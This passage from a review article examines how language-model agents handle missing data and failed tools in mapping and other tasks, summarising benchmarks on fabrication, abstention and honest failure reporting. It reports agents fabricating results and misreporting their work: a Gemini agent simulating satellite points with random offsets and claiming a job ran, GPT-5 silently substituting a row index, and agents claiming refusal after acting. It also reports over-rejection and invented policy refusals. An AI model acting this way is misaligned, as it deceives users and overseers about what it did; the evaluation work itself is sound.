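New York is clearly ahead, but London comes last and Sucre does better than Beijing. The choice of questions may explain this. Volunteers have mapped London down to its corner shops, while the map of a smaller city may contain mainly its better-known places, which are easier to recognise. The comparison doesn't control for how well known each place is. A better test would compare answers about a famous hospital and a small primary school in the same town. Facts that appear rarely in training text ought to be the hardest to recall, but these figures don't show how quickly errors increase as facts become rarer.

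### Training a model to reject invented places

The researchers also trained models to prefer true answers to invented ones. They adapted a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled as good or bad. For each answer, let *r* be the logarithm of the probability that the model in training gives it, divided by the probability that the original model does. Apart from a constant weight, the method assigns these values:

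- true answer: σ(β(*r* − *z*₀))
- invented answer: σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*))

Here σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *z*₀ measures the model's overall drift from the original. Training raises both values, which makes true answers more likely and invented ones less likely. The constant β controls how soon the curve flattens, after which further change brings little benefit. Ordinary KTO uses one β throughout, while the new version, DynamicKTO, uses 0.1 for questions about whether a place exists, 0.3 for relations between places and 0.5 for attributes such as category or area.

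DynamicKTO raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 35.1% to 48.6%, while the best run of ordinary KTO reached 37.5%. The paper's headline improvement of 29.6% is the relative gain over that KTO run, equal to 11 percentage points. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 63.8%. The training examples and test questions came from the same database. No example was identical to a test question, but the same places could appear in both, so the model may have learned facts about particular places without becoming more cautious about others.

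The scoring makes caution hard to detect, because these results come from a version of the test with an extra option, "Cannot Determine", which earns no credit. A model that chooses this option gets the same mark as one that picks the imaginary cafe, though the first is much more useful to someone who needs a list of schools. Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.8% on the original questions and 18.1% on this version, presumably because it often chose "Cannot Determine".

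### Coordinates from memory

*GeoBenchLLM* (Ferreira Rodrigues, Radouane and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a script needs, because some of its questions require coordinates. It combines twelve existing datasets into 421,041 questions, but only 87 ask for a position. The models had no tools or maps to consult. An answer is correct if it lies within a distance *r* of the true position, measured along the Earth's surface.

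| Model | Coordinates correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72% |

The Qwen figures are for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Reasoning changed the scores by four points at most and made the 1.7B model slightly worse, but it raised scores a great deal on the benchmark's pathfinding puzzles. This makes sense, since a model can work out a route from a description but not where a building stands. Ferreira Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that size matters most when a model has to rely on stored knowledge.

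GPT-OSS-120B's score of 72% has a margin of error of about nine points because the test had only 87 questions. A more serious limitation is that the paper doesn't state the radius within which an answer counts as correct. A radius of 50 kilometres would be fair for "where is Athens?" but far too large for the school request.

Even correctly recalled coordinates may not be precise enough. If a model gives the hospital's latitude and longitude correctly to two decimal places, rounding can still shift each by up to 0.005 degrees. At 42° north, that is 555 metres north or south and about 412 metres east or west, for a combined error of up to 691 metres. A 500-metre zone drawn around the rounded point could therefore exclude the hospital itself, and the script would still print a plausible number of schools.

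Neither benchmark tests whether models can reproduce boundaries. The outline of a town or a hospital's grounds may need hundreds of coordinate pairs, so models presumably recall boundaries less well than single points.

### Synthetic data in place of measurements

A model can also generate a whole dataset. *This month the simulation and hallucination has gotten so bad*, a post on Google's developer forum from August 2026, describes this happening in a project that seems to involve searching for shipwrecks in the Great Lakes. The user was working with Gemini models and wanted maps based on satellite images and on measurements from ICESat-2, a NASA satellite that measures heights with a laser. According to the post, one map contained this line:

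```javascript
lat: cl.lat + (Math.random()-0.5)*(i>5?0.06:0.012)
```

`Math.random()` returns a number between 0 and 1, which the code uses to shift each point north or south by a random amount, up to 0.006 degrees (about 670 metres) for the first few points and 0.03 degrees (about 3.3 kilometres) for the rest. Other lines add random variation to the depths and assign each point at random to one of the satellite's six laser beams. The result would look like real measurements, with beam labels, where the actual tracks were sparse.

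Cartographers legitimately shift points by random offsets to keep symbols from overlapping or to protect the privacy of people's homes, and programmers routinely test software on made-up data. The line of code becomes a fabrication only because the map presents its output as satellite tracks, so a reviewer who skims the code might see nothing odd.

The same method would give the school request a neat but meaningless answer. If a script scatters ten imaginary schools around a hospital at 42° north, using the smaller offset in both directions, on average about six will fall within 500 metres of the hospital, only because of the width of the scatter. Someone could check the coordinate system, the buffer and the count and find them all correct.

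The post includes a written rule against simulated data. The rule forbids using random offsets in place of missing measurements and requires the model to report "Data Not Available" instead. It isn't clear whether the rule existed when the model wrote the map code. The user says that simulated work continued after the rule was written, and that in a later session, started to clean up the project, the agent reported a job as running although it had found no way to submit it.

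This is one user's account, and much of its evidence is model output. The list of offending files and the estimate that about 95% of the reported processing was simulated both appear to come from the model, and the user suspected that the audit was partly simulated too. Some entries on the list are harmless, such as dummy objects for automated tests. If the quoted line is genuine, the post is good evidence of one way that mapping code can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Stronger evidence would require someone other than the model to compare the original files with a log of what the agent ran.

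### Invented towns and roads on public maps

Some better-documented inventions have appeared on maps from public agencies. The US National Weather Service published a graphic of wind gusts that included the non-existent towns of "Whata Bod" and "Orangeotild", and later withdrew it. The Washington Post reported the case in January 2026, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution recounts it among recent mistakes by government agencies that used AI.

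According to a May 2026 story, DeKalb County in Georgia sent news organisations a map of recent suspected arsons. The map put roads in the wrong places, and the label for North Indian Creek Drive contained shapes that only resembled letters. Some local news outlets published the map. The interim fire chief apologised and said he thought someone had taken the image from Google. County officials would not confirm whether anyone had used AI.

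Two experts told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the errors were typical of AI images, though neither could be certain. One of them, Pascal Van Hentenryck of Georgia Tech, asked Microsoft's Copilot to make a map of the same fires. Copilot's map arranged the locations in a circle around a college campus and misplaced the streets, much like the county's map. He found the result very convincing. His test shows that a chatbot can produce such a map, but not that one produced the county's.

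These are images, so they are little evidence of how often mapping code goes wrong. An image generator draws the shapes of roads and letters directly, without reading a road layer or calculating a position. A script that draws a real layer takes its street names from the data, so it would not normally garble them, but it can still put a fire in the wrong place if given a bad coordinate. In the DeKalb case, the data also existed. The county's own GIS department had no part in the original map and produced a replacement after the newspaper asked about the errors.

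## Do models say so when the request cannot be met with what they have?

Suppose the folder for the school request contains "hospitals.shp" and a layer of parks, but no layer of schools. Every tool works, and the agent can list the files. It should reply that it can't count the schools because the folder has no layer for them, or ask the user for the file. It shouldn't count something else, such as playgrounds in the parks layer, and present the number as a count of schools.

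Benchmarks that contain only solvable tasks can't show whether a model would say that it lacks the data or tools a request needs. Pothuri and colleagues, for instance, dropped any forum task whose reference answer they couldn't produce from the supplied files. An agent that never reports missing data loses no points on such a test. To detect this failure, a benchmark has to include unsolvable tasks, which nobody could complete with the data and tools supplied.

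### Impossible requests for maps

Krechetova and Kochedykov (2025) built such a benchmark, *GeoBenchX*, which remains the most direct test that combines geography with missing information. Of its 202 tasks, 104 are solvable and 98 are not. The agent has a fixed catalogue of statistical tables, vector layers and rasters, and 23 tools for jobs such as filtering a table, drawing a buffer and colouring a map. It can also call `reject_task`, which returns a standard message that the task cannot be solved.

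The agent's instructions require it to call `reject_task` when the available datasets or tools cannot solve a geographic task, and to treat data as unavailable if they cover only part of the requested area. If the school layer covered only the north of the town, the agent would have to reject the school request, even though it could easily produce a number.

The first version of the study tested seven models from early 2025 or before. Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly rejected 14% of the 98 unsolvable tasks, the lowest share, and o3-mini rejected 76%, the highest. Chance could shift either figure by seven to nine points, which is too little to explain the difference between the two models.

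But o3-mini solved only 21% of the solvable tasks. It was right on about 96 of the 202 tasks overall, while an agent that rejected every request would have been right on 98. So its 76% rejection rate on the unsolvable tasks doesn't show that it was good at spotting missing data, since a model that gives up easily will also reject many impossible tasks. If only one request in ten were unsolvable, which may be closer to ordinary use, the same rates would lower o3-mini's overall accuracy from about 48% to about 27%.

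The trade-off also affects the results for different kinds of task. These figures combine solvable and unsolvable requests, and a task counts only if the agent's solution fully matched the reference:

| Model | Process, join and map (56 tasks) | Spatial operations (53 tasks) | Heatmaps and contour lines (54 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 40% | 13% |
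| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 30% | 32% |
| o3-mini | 46% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | 26% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 36% | 31% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 33% | 12% |

The two small OpenAI models are middling or poor in the first column and far ahead in the last. This is probably because many of the requests in that group were unsolvable, which helped models that readily reject requests, rather than because these two are especially good at contour lines. The length of the solutions fits this explanation. On the heatmap and contour tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7's solutions were on average six steps longer than the reference, while o3-mini's were about the same length. An agent would produce extra steps like these if it kept working on tasks where the reference solution is a rejection.

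A later version of the study added newer models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best overall. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not far behind, and were better at identifying unsolvable tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy because it tended to give some solution rather than reject a task. Some models did reasonably well on both halves of the benchmark, so the trade-off is not inevitable. The percentages are for models from mid-2025 or earlier, which several newer generations have since replaced.

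### What a missing rejection means

The 14% figure doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 3.7 fabricated an answer to the other 86% of the impossible requests. The study's judges were language models that compared the agent's tool calls with those of a reference solution, and Krechetova and Kochedykov say that they did not evaluate the final response. An agent could load the catalogue, find no schools, and tell the user so without calling `reject_task`. The judge would find the wrong sequence of calls, even though the agent had reported the failure honestly. Pothuri and colleagues object more generally that judging by tool calls can mistake a workflow that resembles the right one for a correct result.

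According to the study's notes on errors, instead of rejecting the task, some agents went ahead with whatever part of the area the data covered, and others changed the task into one they could solve. Whether either is honest depends on what the agent tells the user. For example, suppose an agent finds schools only for the north of a town, and four of them are near a hospital. That result is useful if the agent explains that it covers only the north, but answering just "four schools" is a fabrication, because the agent has no evidence about the south.

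Another error on the list is that agents sometimes filtered a table by a remembered spelling of a name, although they had a tool for checking the spellings in the data. Suppose an agent looks for "Saint Mary's Hospital" in a layer that calls it "St Marys Hosp". The filter returns no rows, and the agent may conclude that the hospital is missing. Rejecting the request would be wrong because the data exist, so an agent has to search properly before it says that something isn't there.

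The instructions can also conflict. Besides the rule about rejecting tasks, they say, "When the information is missing try to infer the reasonable values," and they forbid questions to the user. The two rules are compatible if "information" means details of the request, such as the year to map, and not the datasets themselves, which is probably how a person would read it. But if a user asks for 2024 figures and the table stops at 2022, it's unclear whether the agent should infer or reject. Some of the failures to reject may therefore come from models following the rule about inferring instead of the one about rejecting. All seven models received the same rules, so this affects the absolute rates more than the ranking, although models may also differ in which rule they favour.

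### A column that isn't in the table

Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds risk models for lenders, published a different test in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026, which looked at what models substitute for missing data. Twiss wrote a few lines of Python that load a table and then refer to a column the table doesn't have, `index_value`, so the program stops with an error that names the column. Twiss gave the code and the error to several models and asked each to fix the problem and return only the finished code. No change to the code can supply the missing data, so a good answer would point out that the column is absent or help the user look for it.

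Each model had ten trials. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 mostly did something helpful, such as printing the table's actual columns or adding a check that would report the missing column. GPT-5 substituted the row index for the missing column in every trial, and its code ran without an error.

The row index is the position of each row, counted from zero, so in a layer of schools it doesn't describe the schools. If a user asked for the number of pupils near each hospital and the layer had no pupil column, the same substitution would give the first school in the file no pupils, the second school one pupil and the hundredth 99. The totals would look like plausible enrolments for small schools, and they would change if someone sorted the file.

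Ten trials is a small sample, but GPT-5 made this substitution in all of them, so the behaviour was common on this prompt. If the model did so only 70% of the time, ten out of ten would happen in about 3% of such experiments. The larger weakness is that the experiment used only one prompt, so it provides little evidence of how often GPT-5 would invent a column in other code.

The choice of name is a more serious problem. `index_value` sounds like a clumsy way to refer to the row index, and a programmer who found it in a colleague's code might well make the same substitution. A name with no obvious stand-in would have been a better test, such as Han and colleagues' "ACSHHBPOV", which refers to a poverty rate and could not reasonably be mistaken for row numbers.

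Twiss's request for code alone also discouraged the model from explaining what it had assumed. This is only a partial excuse, because code can report a problem without any commentary around it. A script can stop with a message, and GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 found ways to do this under the same instruction. The test is best read as a demonstration that a newer model can turn a visible failure into a silent one. (Twiss blames training on code that users accepted, which is a theory about causes and not something the test could show.)

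### Removed images and missing files

OpenAI has run larger tests of the same kind on its own models. For the GPT-5 system card (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, it asked models questions about charts from scientific papers but removed the charts. OpenAI's o3 still answered confidently about 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

In the closest geographic case, a user asks how many schools appear on a map but forgets to attach it. The model has no information about the map, so any number it gives is fabricated. This makes the case a clearer test of fabrication than *GeoBenchX*, where an agent that fails to reject a task may still have said something true.

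GPT-5 thus handled a missing image well but a missing column badly. The two tests differ in too many ways to compare directly, but it seems important that a model has nothing to use in place of a missing image, while a table without the right column still has other columns and row numbers. Most geographic requests resemble the test with the missing column. A folder without a layer of schools may well have a layer of "education facilities" or "public buildings", and a model can use either without making up any records.

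Newer models can be worse at reporting what blocked their work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

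An omission of this sort can mislead the user even when no value is invented. Suppose a user wants the number of schools near hospitals across five towns, and the file for one town is missing. The agent counts the schools in the other four and reports a total of 31 without mentioning the missing file. The count is correct for those four towns, but the user will take it as the total for all five. A check for invented places or coordinates would find nothing wrong, so the omission can be harder to catch than a made-up school.

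### The same task with and without a gap

The calculation for o3-mini shows why a rejection rate means little by itself. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing every model on pairs of tasks. The tasks involve things like travel bookings, files and bank transfers, so they are only indirect evidence about maps, but the design would suit geographic work well.

A task is a triple (*q*, *e*, τ), where *q* is the user's request, *e* is the simulated environment with its files and records, and τ is the set of tools. Tasks come in pairs. In one task, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other task differs in exactly one component, which gives the agent a reason to abstain by refusing or asking for clarification. For the school request, the researchers could remove "500 metres" from *q*, the school layer from *e*, or the buffer tool from τ.

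The main score, paired accuracy, counts a pair only if the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts scores zero. So does one that always refuses, though it would have matched o3-mini on *GeoBenchX*. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* gets the first version right with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*, so it gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

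In a July 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues report results for 17 models on 263 pairs, divided among eight reasons to abstain. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should have abstained. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 59.4%.

Of the eight reasons, the two closest to this subject are a missing parameter, where the request omits a detail it needs, and insufficient tools, where the agent has no tool for a necessary step.

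| Model | Missing parameter, both versions right | Insufficient tools, both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 75.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 86.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 55.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 43.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 50.9% |
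| Average of all 17 models | 51.0% | 67.1% |

Each reason has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried each task once, so any single figure could be off by 15 points or more. The averages are steadier, and they suggest that models detect a missing tool more reliably than a missing detail.

Some of the failures in the table come from the solvable version, so Liu and colleagues also report how often a model abstained correctly when it had completed the solvable version of the same pair. Averaged over the 17 models, this rate was 63% for missing parameters and 78% for insufficient tools. Three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 100% for insufficient tools. No model got above 76.1% for missing parameters, so even the best one went wrong on about a quarter of the tasks it could do when the missing detail was supplied.

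This matches the fire-station maps in Han and colleagues' study, where the models chose a radius because nobody had given them one. A model can easily fill in a reasonable distance, but a missing tool is harder to hide because the step doesn't happen at all.

None of the eight reasons exactly matches a missing file, the most obvious gap in geographic work. An agent usually discovers that a file is missing only after it has started, so the closest equivalents in the benchmark are the problems that appear during execution: tools that fail, sources that contradict each other and new risks. In 74% of the failures in these groups, a tool's result had already shown the problem and the agent carried on. Similarly, an agent that lists the folder and sees no school layer may still report a count of schools.

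Conflicting sources were the hardest of the eight, with an average paired accuracy of 28%. In one example, the user wants confirmation that a file is the approved 2024 draft, but its metadata give the version as 2024 and a registry gives it as 2025. Geographic data often conflict like this. A ministry's list may show a school as closed while OpenStreetMap still shows it as open, and a count that uses either source without mentioning the other hides the disagreement.

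### Silence and false answers

A failure to abstain can take several forms, and Liu and colleagues separate them by what the agent did and what it said. Across all the tasks where the agent should have abstained, the outcomes were:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Went ahead and did not refuse | 19.7% |
| Held back but did not clearly say so | 17.8% |
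| Took the action, then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

About half of the failures left the user with a confident but unjustified result. In most of the others, the agent avoided the harmful step but didn't clearly tell the user that anything was wrong. Kimi K2.5 did this in 37.6% of its runs. In a mapping task, the user might get a summary of the hospital layer but no count, and would have to work out that the school data was missing.

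The smallest group is the most alarming, because its seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The comparable mistake in GIS would be deleting the old layer of schools before checking that the new one exists.

Models that completed the solvable version of a task were, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the unsolvable version (average correlation −0.10). Newer generations of Claude and Gemini improved mainly by abstaining more accurately, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting and worse at abstaining. This may help explain how GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol could behave more properly in other respects while mentioning fewer of the obstacles they met.

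Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the 17 models that did better at abstaining than at acting, with 79.0% against 76.5%. The year before, Claude models had been unusually unlikely to reject tasks on *GeoBenchX*. The two benchmarks use different tasks and instructions, so the contrast doesn't establish a trend, but it's a good reason not to apply the 2025 ranking to current models.

Language models wrote the tasks and environments. Three people who checked a sample of 100 pairs rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed, so a few bad pairs can't explain a 21-point difference between acting and abstaining. The requirement for an explicit refusal or question matters more, because an agent that takes the action while hedging fails the test even if its reply states every assumption it made.

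### Stated and unstated assumptions

That strictness is more appropriate for bank transfers than for maps. If a user leaves out the distance, a model can write "I assumed 500 metres" and produce a count. This does no harm and isn't a fabrication, because the user can see the assumption. Many users would prefer it to being asked a question.

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) describes how 18 models behave on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or limiting a child's screen time. Each model attempted every task three times and could search the web, run Python or ask a simulated user questions. A judge model then labelled each of the 4,644 transcripts on 23 kinds of behaviour, including how the agent handles missing information.

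Qwen and Google's models often filled in missing details without asking the user or stating their assumptions. GPT and Claude models, except the smaller ones in each family, tended to state theirs. In one example, a model plans a trip on the unstated assumption that the user has a car, and a user who relies on public transport finds out only after booking a room. A model writing a mapping script could make a similar mistake if it measured "within 500 metres" in a straight line, without saying so, when the user meant walking distance along the streets.

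The pattern was similar when a user's requirements conflicted. GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and suggested an alternative, again with exceptions among the smaller models. Qwen and especially Google's models more often broke or changed a requirement without clearly telling the user. These models resemble the *GeoBenchX* agents that turned an impossible task into a possible one, except that here the judge read what the agent told the user.

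Google's place in these results agrees fairly well with *AgentAbstain*, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score for missing parameters there. Song and colleagues didn't test that model. The Google models they tested were Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of Gemma 4, a family of smaller models. The corresponding small model in *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3 Flash, had the worst score of all 17 models for missing parameters. A model's size may matter as much here as the company that made it. Song and colleagues also found a large difference between Claude's Opus and Haiku models across the 23 behaviours, and they warn against choosing an agent by its family alone.

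When three people applied the same rules to a sample of transcripts, the judge agreed with their majority about 84% of the time, so roughly one label in six is open to dispute. Errors at that rate could blur the difference between two similar models, but they are unlikely to create a consistent pattern across model families. The profiles stayed recognisable when the researchers rebuilt them from entirely different sets of tasks, which suggests that a model's way of handling gaps may carry over to subjects the benchmark doesn't cover, perhaps including geography.

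Testing whether a model would mention a missing file is more reliable than asking it. When Song and colleagues asked the models how they usually behave, the replies matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 points. A user can test an agent by taking a request it can already handle, moving the school layer out of the folder, and running the request again.

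## What do models report when a tool fails or returns nothing usable?

An agent that finds no school layer in the folder may turn to an online map service instead. Suppose it asks the service for all schools within 500 metres of the hospital. Here are three replies it might get, invented for illustration:

```json
{"status": "error", "message": "request timed out"}

{"status": "ok", "schools": []}

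{"status": "ok", "schools": ["Hill Road Primary", "St Anne's",
```

After the timeout, the agent can try again. If the service still doesn't respond, an honest reply says so and gives no count.

The empty list is harder to interpret. It may be correct, since some hospitals have no school nearby, but the agent may also have searched for the wrong category, or the service may have no data for this town. An honest agent would report that the service listed no schools in the area and that it hasn't confirmed there are none. The agent could check by requesting every school in the town. If that list is empty too, something is probably wrong with the search or the service's data.

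The last reply breaks off after two names, so the agent can say that there are at least two schools and that the list is incomplete. Answering just "two schools" would be a fabrication, because nothing in the reply shows that the list ends there. Here the missing bracket shows that the reply was cut off, but many map services cap the number of records in one reply, and a capped list can look complete.

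Sethi and colleagues call a failure signalled if the tool's reply includes an error, as with the timeout. In an unsignalled failure, the reply has a success status, but its content is missing, damaged or out of date.

None of the studies that measure how models report such failures centres on geographic tools. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* found no spatial counterpart to the general research on hallucination and robustness, and describes this as the most significant gap in the literature it reviewed. *GeoJSON Agents* (2025), which tests agents on a common format for map data, acknowledges that its benchmark doesn't thoroughly cover abnormal inputs, inconsistent data or unsolvable tasks. Pothuri and colleagues judged agents by their output files and tool calls, so their results don't show what an agent told the user after a tool failed.

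Mapping tools do fail without warning, though. The helper function that gave Han and colleagues' agent a satellite image in the wrong shape raised no error. The measurements below come from other fields, such as banking records, sales databases and metal printing.

### Declared and undeclared errors

Sethi and colleagues built 1,024 test items from eight types of tool failure and 16 fictional systems, including banking, inventory, flights and weather. Each query is for one exact value, such as an account balance. The model must call the tool on its first turn and may call it again on the next two, but it gets the same unusable payload every time. The model has no other source for the value, so it should always report the failure.

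A second model labelled each reply as an honest report, a hedged answer (a value with a warning), a fabrication or an unfaithful refusal. An unfaithful refusal gives no value and cites a policy, permission or limitation that doesn't apply.

The dishonest rate is (*N*_F + *N*_U) / *N*, where *N*_F is the number of fabrications, *N*_U the number of unfaithful refusals and *N* the number of trials. The main results cover 688 of the items. In the other 336, the query asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so a reply that the model couldn't look it up was true, but the judge tended to mark such replies as unfaithful.

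The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under a prompt like those in deployed products, which told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.10% of its replies were dishonest. That is 97 replies, and all but one were fabrications. Without that instruction, the rate was 10.17%. The type of failure made a much larger difference:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest, neutral prompt | Dishonest, deployment prompt |
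|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Garbled text in place of the value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired information | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| A reply without the necessary field | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| A declared server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| A declared timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Each percentage is based on 86 replies. Under the deployment prompt, the model was dishonest after 97 of the 516 undeclared errors (19%) and none of the 172 declared ones. The true rate for declared errors could still be nearly 2%, but chance can't explain a gap this large.

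The 45.3% is less alarming than it looks, because it also counts as fabrications the replies that repeat the unusable content as if it were the answer. An invented balance could deceive someone, but hardly anyone would be deceived by "The balance is [REDACTED]". In a mapping script, "[REDACTED]" in place of a latitude would probably just cause a crash. Outdated information may be the greater danger for geographic work, since an old list of schools looks just like a current one.

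Gemini also almost never warned users about a doubtful value. The "hedged" label occurred once in 5,111 responses.

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software package whose built-in prompt gives the model standing instructions. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions for what a model should do when a tool fails. When they tested three of the prompts, the dishonest rate was 12.06% with smolagents', 13.41% with LlamaIndex's and 24.67% with CrewAI's. The last two figures come from a different procedure, in which the model answered a replayed exchange in a single turn, and they include items that the main analysis left out. CrewAI's rate can therefore be compared with LlamaIndex's but not with the 14.10%. Of the three prompts, CrewAI's has the most forceful instruction to give a final answer, which may explain its higher rate.

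The study's tools are stubs, small programs that return prepared outputs, so it measures how a model treats a failure and not how often real tools fail. Most of the results come from one model, released in 2025. Three others, tested under fewer prompts, fabricated more under the deployment prompt than under the neutral one, by 6 to 17 percentage points. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, belongs to the same family as the main model and may favour that model's style. One person checked 30 of the judge's labels and agreed with 94% of those for items in the main analysis. Mislabelling at that rate could shift the 14.10% somewhat, but it wouldn't produce the split between declared and undeclared errors.

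### When is "none found" a fabrication?

Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, reports a far higher rate from a similar test of four older models on 30 routine office requests. Every tool reply had a success status but returned only an empty list, a null value, an unexplained error code or a record containing just an identifier. Of the models' 396 usable replies, 56.6% counted as fabrications. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a rate of 74.6%, and the other three were between 50% and 55%.

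Much of the difference between Singh's results and those of Sethi and colleagues probably comes from how Singh defines fabrication. Singh counts "no transactions found" as a fabrication if the reply presents it as a real result. In one example, a reply that there seemed to be no profile data for a user counted as a fabrication. In another, a reply that the model was unable to retrieve the profile and that the data might not be available counted as honest. Many users would hardly notice the difference. "No transactions found" may also be true, because a working database returns an empty list for an account with no transactions.

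The strict definition makes more sense for the school request. An empty list alone can't support a claim about the town, such as "There are no schools within 500 metres." If the model reports "The service listed no schools" instead, the user knows where the answer came from and can compare it with the town's own records.

Singh also added a standard line about privacy and data security to the prompt, and invented policy refusals rose from 1 in 396 replies (0.25%) to 15 in 380 (3.95%). Nine of the 15 concerned medical records, and none concerned account balances or stock levels. A geographic agent might do the same when a search for a home address fails. If its reply cites privacy rules that don't exist, the operator has no reason to look for the broken service.

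### Half a table

The requests in these two studies need only one lookup. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) used longer tasks, which take at least two to seven tool calls. The agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server while the researchers introduced nine kinds of fault. Every task had another route to the right answer. Four agents completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault, and a judge compared each final answer with the known result.

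| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered about equally often, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would make the two look similar.

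The most dangerous fault was a tool returning only some of the data and marking the call as a success, after which 38.3% of runs ended in a fabrication. In one case, an agent read half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the real total was $48,750. By contrast, when the operating system denied access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure and 15.3% in a fabrication.

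The 38.3% fabrication rate may be too low. Of the 324 runs in this group, 17 never triggered the fault, and in another 84 it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. If the agents fabricated nothing in those 101 runs, the rate in the other 223 would be about 56%. However, the judge counted any wrong value as a fabrication, including mistakes unrelated to the fault.

Cut-off replies caused little trouble in Sethi and colleagues' test, where the rate was only 3.5%. The missing part contained the one value the model needed, so it had nothing to report. But an agent that has half a table can still calculate a total that looks normal. For example, an agent counting schools can get a plausible number from half of the map service's list.

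### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated less often when they had retried a failing call several times, though one might expect repeated failure to make fabrication more likely. Among runs with a lasting fault, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of cases and reported the failure honestly in 82.2%. Agents that repeated it once or not at all fabricated in 20.7%.

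An agent is more likely to retry after an error message, and error messages tend to lead to honest reports anyway. A shortened table gives no visible error, so those runs all fall in the group with few retries. The correlation between retries and honest reports therefore doesn't show that retrying makes an agent honest.

The researchers therefore looked separately at partial and garbled data. In 554 of the 609 runs where one of these faults occurred, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabrication. They call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first receives them and builds its answer on them without retrying or mentioning a problem. The agent repeated the call more than once in only 55 runs, too few to show whether repeating it helps.

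Another experiment gives better evidence that the content of the payload causes the difference. The researchers kept the tool, the point of failure and its persistence the same, and changed only what came back:

| Payload | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Statement that the data are unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

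The agents answered correctly more often when the tool returned nothing than when it returned part of the data, presumably because getting nothing led them to look for another approach. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a clear message that the data were unavailable. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, fabricated in 37% and 33% of runs respectively, so it evidently had trouble even with the clear message.

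In the standard set-up, the agents write out their reasoning before each action. When the researchers removed this step, fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, while correct answers stayed almost the same, at 45.5%. The extra fabrications therefore took the place of honest failures, which fell from 37.1% to about 29%. With partial data, the fabrication rate went from 38% to 52%. Written reasoning probably gives an agent a chance to notice that a table looks too short. Even with it, though, more than a third of the runs with partial data ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. (Both this paper and Sethi and colleagues' also test remedies, with considerable success.)

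### Wrong answers after a declared error

The two studies' results on declared errors seem to conflict. Sethi and colleagues saw no dishonest replies after a timeout under their deployment prompt, while 14.7% of Kaynar and colleagues' runs with a timeout ended in a fabrication, as did 13.9% of their runs with a network error.

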